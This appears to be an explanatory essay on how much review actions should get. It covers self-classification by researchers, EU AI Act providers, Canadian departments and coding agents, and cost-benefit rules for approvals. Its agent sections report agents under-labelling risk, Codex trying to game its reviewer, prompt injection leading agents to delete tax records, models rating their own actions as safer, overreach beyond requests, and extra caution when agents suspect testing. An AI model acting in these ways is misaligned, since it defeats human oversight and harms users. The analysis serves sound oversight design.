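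### How extra reviews can catch less

If a person's attention falls with each prompt, prompting them about more actions can lead them to stop fewer harms. Suppose the harness requests approval for only the 20 riskiest actions in each of 100 sessions, and ten of those 2,000 actions are harmful. A person who catches 17% of harmful actions stops 1.7 of the ten on average.

Now suppose the harness also prompts the person to review 80 routine actions in every session, and just one of these 8,000 extra actions is harmful. The person sees 100 prompts per session. Suppose they catch 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts of each session and 5% in the rest. If the 11 harmful actions are spread evenly, the person catches about 11% of them, or 1.2, which is fewer than they caught with a fifth as many reviews.

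In general, the number of harms caught is

harms caught = harmful actions reviewed × share that the reviewer catches.

Adding reviews backfires when the catch rate falls by a larger proportion than the number of harmful actions under review rises. Here the number of harmful actions rose by 10%, from ten to 11, while the catch rate dropped by about a third. If the extra 8,000 actions had contained ten harmful ones instead of one, the person would have stopped 2.2 harms, and the additional prompts would have helped a little. The result therefore depends on what the new prompts contain and on how quickly attention falls, for which Anthropic's experiment is only a rough guide.

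The same thing could happen in a planning office that has to screen every garden shed proposal, but nobody has measured how a planner's accuracy changes over a day of applications.

### When a careful person is still worth the time

Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves is compatible with the experiment. The experiment tested people who had to approve a stream of mostly routine commands, not an engineer who stops to study one change to a database they know well. The classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and a miss rate that is tolerable for test files may be far too high for a company's only copy of its customer records. The engineer may also know things that the classifier can't find out, such as whether another team is using the database that afternoon.

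Some companies that use auto mode already divide the work this way. Kunsman said the decision depends on how much time the agent saves, what it could plausibly get wrong, and "how catastrophic that would be". Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

High stakes alone don't make people careful, though. For six of the seven action types in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. So telling people to concentrate is unlikely to be enough.

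Giving reviewers better information may help more. Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live settings without close review. They may just be more careful, but a diff gives a reviewer something definite to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

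Fewer prompts also leave more time for each decision. At eight seconds each, 100 prompts take about 13 minutes. If the harness prompted the engineer about only the five most serious changes, the engineer could spend more than two and a half minutes on each in the same total time, long enough to find out which database a command will reach and whether a recent backup exists.

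## How accurate are applicants who classify their own projects?

Like the state road engineers mentioned earlier, applicants who choose their own review tier know their projects well but benefit from choosing a light one. The closest thing to a direct test of their accuracy comes from research ethics.

### A pilot with 542 studies

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of ten US federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal research money, built an online form called a wizard. Researchers answered questions about a planned study, and software applied the government's published flowcharts to decide whether the study was exempt from ethics review. Between 2014 and 2017, ten volunteer universities tested the form on 542 studies, which their review boards also judged independently. Schneider and McCutcheon reported the results in 2018, and the Association for Psychological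 Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* summarises them.

| What happened | Studies |
|---|---|
| Flagged for vulnerable participants, conflicting relationships or other concerns | About 160 |
| Flagged because the researcher seemed confused about definitions | 120 |
| Fully processed, and the board agreed with the form | About 214 |
| Fully processed, and the board disagreed | About 50 |

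The form's result matched the board's for 81% of the 264 studies that the form fully processed. Those were the more straightforward half, since the software had set aside studies such as those involving children or prisoners, or those in which instructors would study their own students.

According to the summary, agreement "might have been as high as 94%" if two kinds of disagreement were counted as agreement. In at least ten cases the university had stricter rules than the government required, and in up to 23 the researcher had misunderstood the exempt categories. Counting the first kind is fair because the form was built to apply federal rules. Counting the second makes sense for judging the software, but such misunderstandings are a risk of letting applicants classify their own projects. Counting only the ten local-rule cases as agreement gives a rate of about 85%, which is the better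 estimate of how well researchers and the form did together.

The summary doesn't divide the 50 or so disagreements into missed cases and needless reviews. The ten caused by stricter local rules must be studies that the form exempted, correctly under federal rules, but that the board wanted to review. According to the summary, the form also didn't screen properly for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, in studies that could identify the participants. That fault could only produce missed cases. These can do more harm than needless reviews, which take some of a researcher's time, because a participant whose drug use becomes public could lose a job.

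Agreement with a board is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because boards make mistakes, as Hall and colleagues found at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

The bigger limitation is that researchers in the pilot had little reason to cheat, because the boards reviewed every study regardless of the researcher's answers. Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, a set of instructions for taking part in a trial of the form, says that the form gave an "unofficial determination" and that the researcher copied a code from it into the usual application. The pilot therefore measured honest mistakes. Applicants whose answers decide whether they are reviewed might make the same mistakes, and also others that help them avoid review.

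### How universities use these forms

After the pilot, the developers narrowed the form to surveys, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of existing data. They moved the disqualifying questions to the beginning, so a researcher in one demonstration learned in under four minutes that the project was ineligible. They also added questions about drug use, mental illness, immigration status and other sensitive subjects, and now refer studies on these subjects to the board if the data identify people.

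Young (2019) explains in *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* that US rules give institutions some discretion over who makes exempt determinations. Three universities have used that discretion differently.

| University | Who or what decides | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa State | Software | Staff compare a written description with the answers and may monitor the study later |
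| Utah | Software | None before the study starts |
| Oregon | Staff, after the researcher's self-assessment | Always, before the study starts |

Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) describes a form with only closed questions, such as yes-or-no items. Only simple, low-risk projects without outside funding can use it. The researcher and the head of department sign the form, and the researcher then submits a separate written description of the study. The software issues the exemption as soon as the description arrives, so the research can begin before anyone reads the description. Staff check it later and revoke the exemption if it contradicts the answers on the form. The university calls this check temporary and plans to reduce or drop it once the form has proved accurate.

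Utah relies more on the researcher. Under the University of Utah's *Exempt Research* (2025), an algorithm evaluates the researcher's answers and the system issues a letter of exemption. The researcher has to attach any consent script and questionnaires, but no reviewer looks at the study, and the researcher is responsible for the "adequacy, consistency, and accuracy" of the answers. Researchers can ask for a human decision instead.

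According to the University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions*, researchers use the form to see whether their project may qualify for an exemption and which documents to prepare. They can't start until staff have confirmed the exemption. Requiring confirmation catches more mistakes than letting researchers decide for themselves, but it saves staff less work.

Self-certification can greatly reduce review work. *Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* reports that formal submissions fell steeply after one review board piloted a self-certification form in 2013 for projects that aim to improve a service and may not count as research. The drop shows that people used the form, but it is weak evidence that they classified their projects accurately, because submissions would also fall if people were wrongly certifying real research as something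 else.

### Asking for facts instead of verdicts

To answer "Is your study exempt?" well, researchers have to know the rules, apply them correctly and ignore the fact that one answer would let them start tomorrow. If they are instead asked factual questions, such as "Will anyone under 18 take part?", they describe the study and the software applies the rules in the same way for everybody.

Facts are also easier to check than judgments of risk. If a researcher answers that no children will take part, but the recruitment poster is addressed to schoolchildren, the answer is plainly false. A researcher who wrongly judged the study to be low-risk can defend that as a reasonable opinion.

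But a question that looks factual can still require a legal judgement. The pilot's form flagged 120 studies because researchers seemed to struggle with the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects". For example, a teacher who compares two ways of teaching fractions might not realise that this could count as research. The developers responded by adding explanations and contrasting examples. Some judgements are hard to remove altogether, and one of Iowa State's conditions is still that the research "must present low/no risk".

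Factual questions can also reveal which answers lead to an exemption. A researcher who is turned away for collecting names could go back, answer "no" when asked about names, and collect them anyway. Utah makes this a little harder because researchers cannot request the automatic route. The system offers it only after they have answered questions in the ordinary application.

### Leaving Europe's high-risk list

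The EU's AI Act lets companies classify their own systems, with much more money at stake. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its heaviest requirements to "high-risk" AI systems. Its Annex III (unrelated to the environmental directive's) lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, grading students and judging creditworthiness. A system for a listed use is normally high-risk, so its provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight, among other things.

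Article 6(3) gives the provider a way out. It can declare a listed system not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* reproduces from the amended Act:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
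- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like a person's work performance or reliability.

Suppose a company sells software to recruiters. A tool that sorts incoming documents into CVs, cover letters and references probably performs a narrow procedural task, but one that ranks the candidates does not, and it would almost certainly involve profiling. Other tools fall in between, such as one that summarises each CV for the recruiter. A summary might only save reading time, or it might determine who gets an interview by leaving out a candidate's best qualification. The company that wants to sell the tool is the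 first to judge whether its task is narrow and procedural.

No authority has to approve that judgement in advance. Before selling the system, the provider must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. It must also give the assessment to national authorities on request. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt the classification can evaluate the system and require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, under the procedure summarised in the European Commission's *Article 80*. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to get around those rules, it faces a fine, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal.

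### The 2026 changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the exemption and the duty to document it but shortened the database entry. Providers no longer have to submit a summary of their reasons for considering the system not high-risk, or name the countries where it is available. They must still register which of the four conditions they rely on. A job applicant who looked up a recruitment tool could therefore learn that the provider relies on the "narrow procedural task" condition, but not the provider's reasons. Only the authorities can demand the full assessment.

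The lawmakers justified the change as a way to cut costs, while calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Losing the list of countries does little harm to surveillance or accountability. The loss of the reasons matters more, because outsiders who know how a tool is used can no longer read them and are well placed to notice a bad argument.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The amended text has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. As of December 2026, Article 6(3) is law but does not yet apply, so nobody can measure how accurate providers' declarations are. The procedure authorities use to challenge a declaration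 has applied since August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, but they will have few declarations to challenge for another year.

How much the exemption covers will depend on how authorities read it. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, show how the Commission would limit generous readings. For example, a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

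Lawyers who have analysed the draft expect little leniency. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) says the Commission treats the four conditions as a complete list and interprets them narrowly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) adds that having a person make the final decision does not by itself take a system off the high-risk list. It also cites Commission examples in which detecting duplicate documents is procedural, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for a human assessment is not. Examples like these make part of the classification a question of fact, because anyone can see whether a tool produces such labels.

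The draft also covers systems split into parts. A provider might build a recruitment product from one module that extracts qualifications, another that compares them with the job description and a third that orders the results. Each module could look procedural, but together they rank candidates, so the Commission would assess them as one system. It would do the same for AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

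### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments use a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to classify their own systems for automating administrative decisions, such as those on benefit claims. A department must complete the assessment before the system goes live. The senior official responsible for the programme completes, approves and publishes it, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

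The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, data quality and ways to appeal. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it can take 15% off its raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines one of four levels:

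| Score | Level | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate |
| 51–75% | III | High |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high |

A system with a raw score of 90 would be at 53%, which is Level III. If its department scored 62 or more on safeguards, the system's score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including for outside peer review and how much people must take part in decisions.

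The questionnaire includes factual questions, such as whether a system uses personal information, and questions that require judgement, such as how badly a wrong decision could affect somebody's rights or health. The section on these impacts accounts for 52 of the 169 points, nearly a third.

The instructions also favour low scores, because an official who doesn't know the answer to a question should select the option with the fewest points. Suppose a system would score 45 points, or 27%, if the department answered everything correctly, but nobody on the team knows where some of the data came from. If that question is worth three points, choosing the lowest option reduces the score to 42, just under 25%, and the system falls from Level II to Level I. A department may therefore face lighter requirements because it knows less about its system. Giving unknown answers the highest score would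 be safer and would give the team a reason to find out.

Some features of the process help prevent departments from scoring their own projects too low. Departments complete the questionnaire early in the design and again before launch, when they can compare their answers with the system they built. They must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. They also have to publish the results, and outsiders read them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* describes an immigration lawyer who uses the assessments to understand how automated systems affect clients' cases.

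None of this shows how often departments choose the right level. The government has reviewed and revised the questionnaire several times, but that doesn't check whether departments answer it correctly. An audit would have independent assessors re-score a sample of systems, as Hall and colleagues did with research protocols, but there doesn't seem to be a published one. Peer review can't fully replace an audit because the score helps determine how much peer review a system gets, so a system that scores too low may miss the review that would have caught the mistake.

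### Keeping applicants honest

Applicants can misclassify their own projects because they misunderstand a question or because a lighter review suits them. The pilot measured mostly the first kind of error. Evidence of the second kind comes from other fields. For example, EU public contracts cluster just below the value at which stricter rules apply.

Factual questions mainly help with misunderstandings, and they have the best evidence behind them, since researchers who answered them agreed with their boards about four times in five. But the pilot had no comparison group of researchers who simply gave a verdict, so it can't show how much the questions helped. Giving half the researchers the factual questions and asking the other half only for a verdict would measure that without much extra work.

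Publishing declarations makes a dishonest answer riskier, because a competitor, a journalist or somebody harmed by the project may spot it. The Canadian lawyer's experience shows that people use published assessments, but not that officials fill them in more carefully as a result. The effect also depends on how much is published, and the EU has just removed the part of the entry that would have been most useful to a critic.

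Random audits can deter false answers and measure how common they are, if the auditors classify each project from scratch. Checking only that the paperwork is in order isn't enough. Routine audits at the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, seem to have missed nearly all the wrongly exempted studies. Iowa State's comparison of answers with written descriptions is closer to reclassifying projects, but its guidance doesn't give the share of studies that failed.

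Penalties work only if applicants think they might be caught. For a company that cares only about money, a false declaration doesn't pay if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects it × penalty > cost of the review avoided.

Suppose a full review would cost €100,000, authorities audit 2% of declarations, and an audit detects half of the false ones. The penalty would have to exceed €10 million to deter a false declaration. If authorities audited 20%, €1 million would be enough. The EU's fines for deliberate misclassification are untested because the duties that providers might try to avoid don't apply until December 2027. Authorities will also have to prove what the provider intended, which is difficult when classification requires judgement and the provider can say it judged honestly. Fines also don't prevent mistakes by researchers who misread the question.

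A university can take away a researcher's right to self-classify without proving intent. Iowa State already revokes an individual study's exemption if the written description contradicts the answers, whatever the reason. A university could go further and send all of a researcher's studies to the board for two years after a serious error. Iowa State's guidance gives no figures on revocations, so it isn't evidence that the threat of losing an exemption makes people more careful. The two-year penalty should matter most to applicants who expect to apply again, such as a laboratory that runs 20 surveys a year and would lose a great deal of time. It wouldn't affect a student who will only ever run one.

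## Can an agent classify its own actions?

The threat of a fine or a lost privilege may keep a company or researcher honest, but an agent has no money or career to lose. Several agent systems still let the agent, or the tools it uses, influence how much review an action gets.

### Labels, requests, questions and hints

OpenHands, an open-source system for building coding agents, can have the agent label the risk of its own actions. If a developer turns this on, the harness adds a required field, *security_risk*, to every tool that can change something. The agent fills in the field as it writes the tool call. By default, the harness shows a permission prompt if the risk is high or unknown and runs everything else. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation*, a guide for developers, recommends review for medium-risk actions, but the recommended settings let those actions run without review.

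In Codex, the agent gives a reason when it asks to run a command outside the sandbox. Codex's instructions have also required the agent to request approval before running a destructive command, such as *rm*, that the user didn't ask for. If the agent doesn't ask before trying to leave the sandbox, the operating system blocks the command and no harm results. But if it doesn't ask before running *rm* inside the sandbox, usually nothing else stops the command.

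Other agents stop and ask the user. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a typical set of instructions. The agent may freely edit local files and run tests, but it should check with the user before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people, such as force-pushing or sending a message. The review tier depends entirely on whether the agent notices that its next step fits one of these descriptions.

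A tool can also classify itself. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which a server offers tools and a host, the application the user works in, calls them. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool:

- whether it only reads
- whether its changes may be destructive
- whether repeating a call is safe
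- whether it interacts with outside systems

The server's developer writes these hints once for all future calls. A tool labeled read-only could still delete files, so the Model Context Protocol specification *Tools* (2026) requires hosts to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### What the agent knows

Suppose an agent reads in a project's notes that a service watches a file and cancels any job that someone removes from it. An edit to that file looks like any other, and Claude Code's auto mode would normally allow it without review. The agent is the only part of the system that has connected the file with the jobs, and it could label the edit high risk.

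The label also takes almost no extra compute. It adds a word or two to a tool call the agent is already writing, whereas a separate classifier has to read the session again.

Models can also apply clear rules accurately. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models written policies and cases that the policies settled. The models scored between 97.3% and 100% on a measure that weights each kind of case equally. An agent with a rule such as "label any change to the live database high" would probably follow it if it could identify the live database.

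### Why its label may be wrong

An agent that misjudges an action will probably mislabel its risk too. If it mistakes the live database for a test copy, it will propose deleting the data and label the deletion low risk for the same reason. Labels can therefore be accurate overall and still be useless. If ten of 1,000 actions are harmful and the agent labels all 1,000 low risk, 99% of its labels are correct, but none of the ten harmful actions is flagged for deeper review.

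An agent may also have a reason to under-report, because developers train agents to finish tasks and a high label brings a delay or a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer. They also found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving a command.

Outsiders can also influence a label. One of OpenHands' example programs demonstrates the risk field by asking the agent to print "hello world" and mark this as a high-risk action. A malicious web page could similarly ask the agent to mark an action as low-risk.

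*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar, using a tool that deleted notes only if the call included *confirm=true*, a setting that the agent could fill in itself. The user asked the agent to delete an old draft, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete some tax records too. Even when the planted text didn't mention the setting, the agents supplied it and deleted the tax records in 127 of 169 attempts. A confirmation that the agent can give itself therefore adds very little protection. The five models were all cheap ones, though, and one of them never attempted the deletion, so stronger models may resist better.

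Even an honest and careful agent may be unable to tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *make clean && make*, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command removes only the build files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

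Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox that it can restore, then shows a separate model what changed. On 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool hid a deletion or an overwrite, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Judging a command by its predicted effects instead of its text reduced harm but not needless blocks, while judging it by its observed effects reduced both. An agent's label for its own action is also a prediction of effects, so it has the same limit.

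### How models rate their own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had just produced the action. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was their own. In a test involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak was its own action.

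The bias also made ratings worse at separating good work from bad. In one test of code changes, a model rating code in a fresh conversation had a 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen broken one. When it wrote and rated the code in the same reply, the chance fell to 89%. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

In OpenHands, the agent writes an action and its risk label in the same reply, the setup in which Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias. However, they tested simple tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain. When the code appeared in a fresh conversation, telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A developer could therefore avoid much of the problem by asking for the label in a separate call, though this would cost more and lose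 some of the agent's context.

### How often agents ask

Pochampally compared what ten models said about an action with what they did, using 48 short scenarios that each gave a user's instruction and some context. When a model judged a proposed action, it could choose to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Every model asked the user less often when it carried out the task itself with simulated tools than when it judged the action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

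Developers therefore can't use how often an agent says it would ask permission to infer how often it will. The models didn't necessarily do harm in all the remaining cases, because the second test didn't show them the proposed action, and a model could have chosen a safer one that needed no permission.

The judgements themselves were also poor. Across a larger set of scenarios, models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where at least two of three human annotators would have held back. They held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where at least two annotators would have acted. The annotators were students, and all three agreed on only about half of the scenarios, so many of these errors are debatable.

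The software around a model seems to affect an agent's behaviour at least as much as the model does. Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) and recorded actions that went beyond the user's request. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with their permission checks off, overreached in 5.4% to 27.7%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

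*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working under strict security restrictions tended to run out of time or finish with a wrong answer instead of stopping early. Those agents had no user to ask, so the result is little evidence about whether agents ask for permission, but it suggests that being blocked doesn't reliably make an agent stop.

### Why good test results may not carry over

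Small changes in the wording of a test's prompts can greatly change its results. Claude Code never overreached when Qu and colleagues' prompts spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it overreached in 17.1% of the same scenarios when they didn't. Real users rarely list what is off limits, so the second version is closer to ordinary use. Pochampally found that equivalent ways of asking the same question changed how often a model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

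Tests of risk ratings often use a fixed set of actions written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that a model's bias in favor of its own actions was often weak or absent on such examples. A model could therefore pass the test and still underrate the risk of its own actions once deployed.

Another problem is that a model might label its actions more carefully, or ask more often, when it suspects it is being tested than it would for a real user. Nobody could tell from the test score alone how much of that caution would remain in real use. More realistic tests help, but a capable model may still notice small signs that a company's files or emails are invented. Checking a sample of labels from real sessions avoids most of this problem, though harmful actions are so rare that the sample would have to be large.

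### Hiding the agent's explanations

Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the results of its tool calls. When Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on the overreach tests. Anthropic suggests this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. An agent might write, for example, that a target is definitely its own. Anthropic therefore removes even the short descriptions that the agent attaches to its commands.

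The evidence for this choice is limited. Anthropic doesn't say how much performance fell, and it describes adding the messages and tool results together, so it's unclear which caused the drop.

The choice also means that when a user says "cancel my job", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed, so it will either block some correct cancellations or risk allowing some wrong ones.

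It also removes the agent's doubts along with its excuses. If an agent writes "I'm not certain all of these jobs are yours" before cancelling them, that is a good reason to look more closely, but the classifier never reads it.

OpenAI says its reviewer does read the agent's messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in OpenAI's test, while Anthropic's classifier caught 83% in Anthropic's test. But OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions, so the difference doesn't show which company made the better choice.

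### What tools declare about themselves

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined a random sample of 195 working servers from the protocol's official registry and found no hints on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. On each server, developers had labelled either all of the tools or none, which suggests that the missing hints reflect developers' habits more than the tools' risks.

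Where a hint exists, the developer may not have given it much thought. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools and found that 52.8% were marked read-only but also set the destructive hint, which has no meaning for read-only tools. One large publisher accounts for much of that share, but it is still 26.0% without that publisher.

The protocol's default is that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. In a host that follows this default, a destructive label adds little, but a safe label can remove a prompt. Most hosts don't follow the default. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits, and in 39 of them a destructive label made no difference because the software either prompted for the tool anyway or never prompted.

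The researchers then paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 of the applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs required no human approval. If every application asked for approval unless a tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%, all involving destructive tools that were wrongly labelled. But users would also have to approve 82.6% of pairs involving tools that only looked destructive, up from 32.5%.

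### Three rules for one command

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old test records. The agent writes a script and proposes to run *python3 cleanup.py*. The harness's own rules send shell commands to an action classifier for a light review. The agent also attaches a risk label, which the harness could use in any of three ways.

| Agent's label | Label decides | Label can only raise the tier | Label ignored |
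|---|---|---|---|
| High | Classifier and person | Classifier and person | Classifier |
| Medium | Classifier | Classifier | Classifier |
| Low | No review | Classifier | Classifier |

If the label decides, a mistaken or dishonest "low" exempts the script from review. If the harness ignores labels, it loses the agent's warning that the script might be connected to the live database. The middle rule keeps the warning and grants no exemption. In symbols,

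tier = max(tier under the harness's rules, tier the agent's label asks for).

Now suppose 100 such commands would do harm. The classifier catches 80% of them, and a person catches half of those it misses. The table shows how many harmful commands each rule would stop.

| How the agent labels the 100 harmful commands | Label decides | Label can only raise the tier | Label ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
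| 50 high, 50 low | 45 | 85 | 80 |
| All low | 0 | 80 | 80 |

An agent can avoid human review by labelling a risky command low-risk, but the classifier will still check the command. At worst, the agent's labels carry no information, and using them gives the same result as ignoring them.

This holds only if the person's review is added to the classifier's. In Anthropic's experiment, the paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, so replacing the classifier with a person could give commands labeled "high" a weaker check. The classifier also shouldn't receive the label, since a "low" might make it more likely to allow the command.

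Some systems, such as OpenHands, already apply versions of this rule. OpenHands lets developers combine the agent's label with fixed checks for dangerous patterns, and uses the highest rating. By default, though, it ignores an "unknown" rating if any other check returns a definite level. A command that the agent can't judge may therefore get no closer review. Similarly, Canada's questionnaire gives the fewest points when officials don't know an answer.

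OpenAI says Codex always asks for approval when a tool's own labels mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only. But Yao and colleagues found that Codex skips the prompt when the labels mark a tool only as read-only, so labels can lower the review tier in Codex too.

### Too many warnings

A label that can only raise the tier can still make review worse if the agent uses it too often. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 commands, of which 100 are harmful, and it gives a high label to 50 of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The classifier stops 40 of those 50 harmful commands, which leaves a person with about 5,000 prompts to read, ten of them harmful. At eight seconds per prompt, reading them all takes about 11 hours.

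A person alert enough to catch half of the ten would prevent five harms in those hours. If the number of prompts cut their catch rate to 5%, they would prevent, on average, one harm in every two such batches. They might also start approving the prompts that the harness would have shown without any label, such as those for changes to a live system. Acting on the agent's warnings would then leave the user worse off than ignoring them.

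A rate of 5% may be optimistic, because Pochampally's models often held back when people would have gone ahead. However, many of those scenarios were designed to be borderline.

After a "high" label, the harness could first run *cleanup.py* in a copy of the project, as Caper does, and prompt the user only if the script deletes something outside the test records. That would work well for local files. If the script connects to a remote database, though, a sandbox without network access would show only that it tried to connect, and somebody would still have to find out which database it was.

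## Where should the line be set, and how can it be checked?

Any screen needs a line to separate actions that need review from those that can run without it. Checking a script like *cleanup.py* might take an engineer a few minutes, while running it unchecked might lose the company a database. Where to set the line depends on how the review time compares with the possible loss, and on how often the reviewer would catch the problem.

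### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the cost of the harm, *r* the chance that a reviewer catches it and *c* the cost of the review. If the action runs without review, the expected loss is *pH*. If somebody reviews it, they spend *c* and still miss some harm, so the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. Review is the cheaper choice when

*pH* > *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H*, which simplifies to *p* × *r* × *H* > *c*.

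The cost *c* includes the reviewer's time, the agent's waiting time and the trouble caused when a reviewer wrongly refuses something harmless.

If a review costs $1 and the harm would cost $10,000, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, is worth using when the chance of harm is above 1 in 1,360. A reviewer that catches 89%, as auto mode's classifier did in the same experiment, is worth using above 1 in 8,900. Other things equal, the chance of harm needed to justify a review is about 6.5 times higher for the weaker reviewer (0.89 ÷ 0.136).

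Costs usually widen that gap. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) estimates that a model can audit one agent action for $0.0028, with a median delay of 0.43 seconds. Eight seconds of an engineer's time at $90 an hour costs $0.20, about 70 times as much. If the classifier cost the same as that audit, the engineer's line would be more than 450 times higher than the classifier's.

The same rule applies to actions that the first reviewer allows. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier stops 89% of those, about one in 9,000 of the remaining actions is harmful. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. At that rate, a quick second check by a person, costing 20 cents, would be worth the cost only if harmful actions caused more than about $35,000 of damage on average. A careful engineer would catch more of them but cost more.

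All these calculations depend on estimates of risk, and reasonable people disagree about those. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Real engineers could easily disagree as much, for example over whether an agent may install a new package.

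### How a longer queue moves the line

The rule so far treats *r* as fixed, but the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% over a long session. Field data also suggest that reviewers become less careful over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, and the researchers didn't measure its quality directly.

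People also find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this effect in experiments where people searched X-ray images. When 2% of images contained a target, rather than 50%, they were less willing to report one and looked at fewer objects in each image. Adding harmless actions to a review queue could therefore tire reviewers and make them more likely to miss dangerous actions, because those would be a smaller share of the queue.

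One more review can make all the others slightly worse, so the rule needs another term:

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c* + (fall in *r*) × (expected harm in the rest of the queue).

Suppose the other actions in the queue carry a total of $2,000 in expected harm, and one more prompt lowers the reviewer's catch rate by half a percentage point. The reviewer would then miss another $10 of expected harm. Adding the $1 cost of the review, the prompt has to prevent at least $11 of expected harm to be worthwhile.

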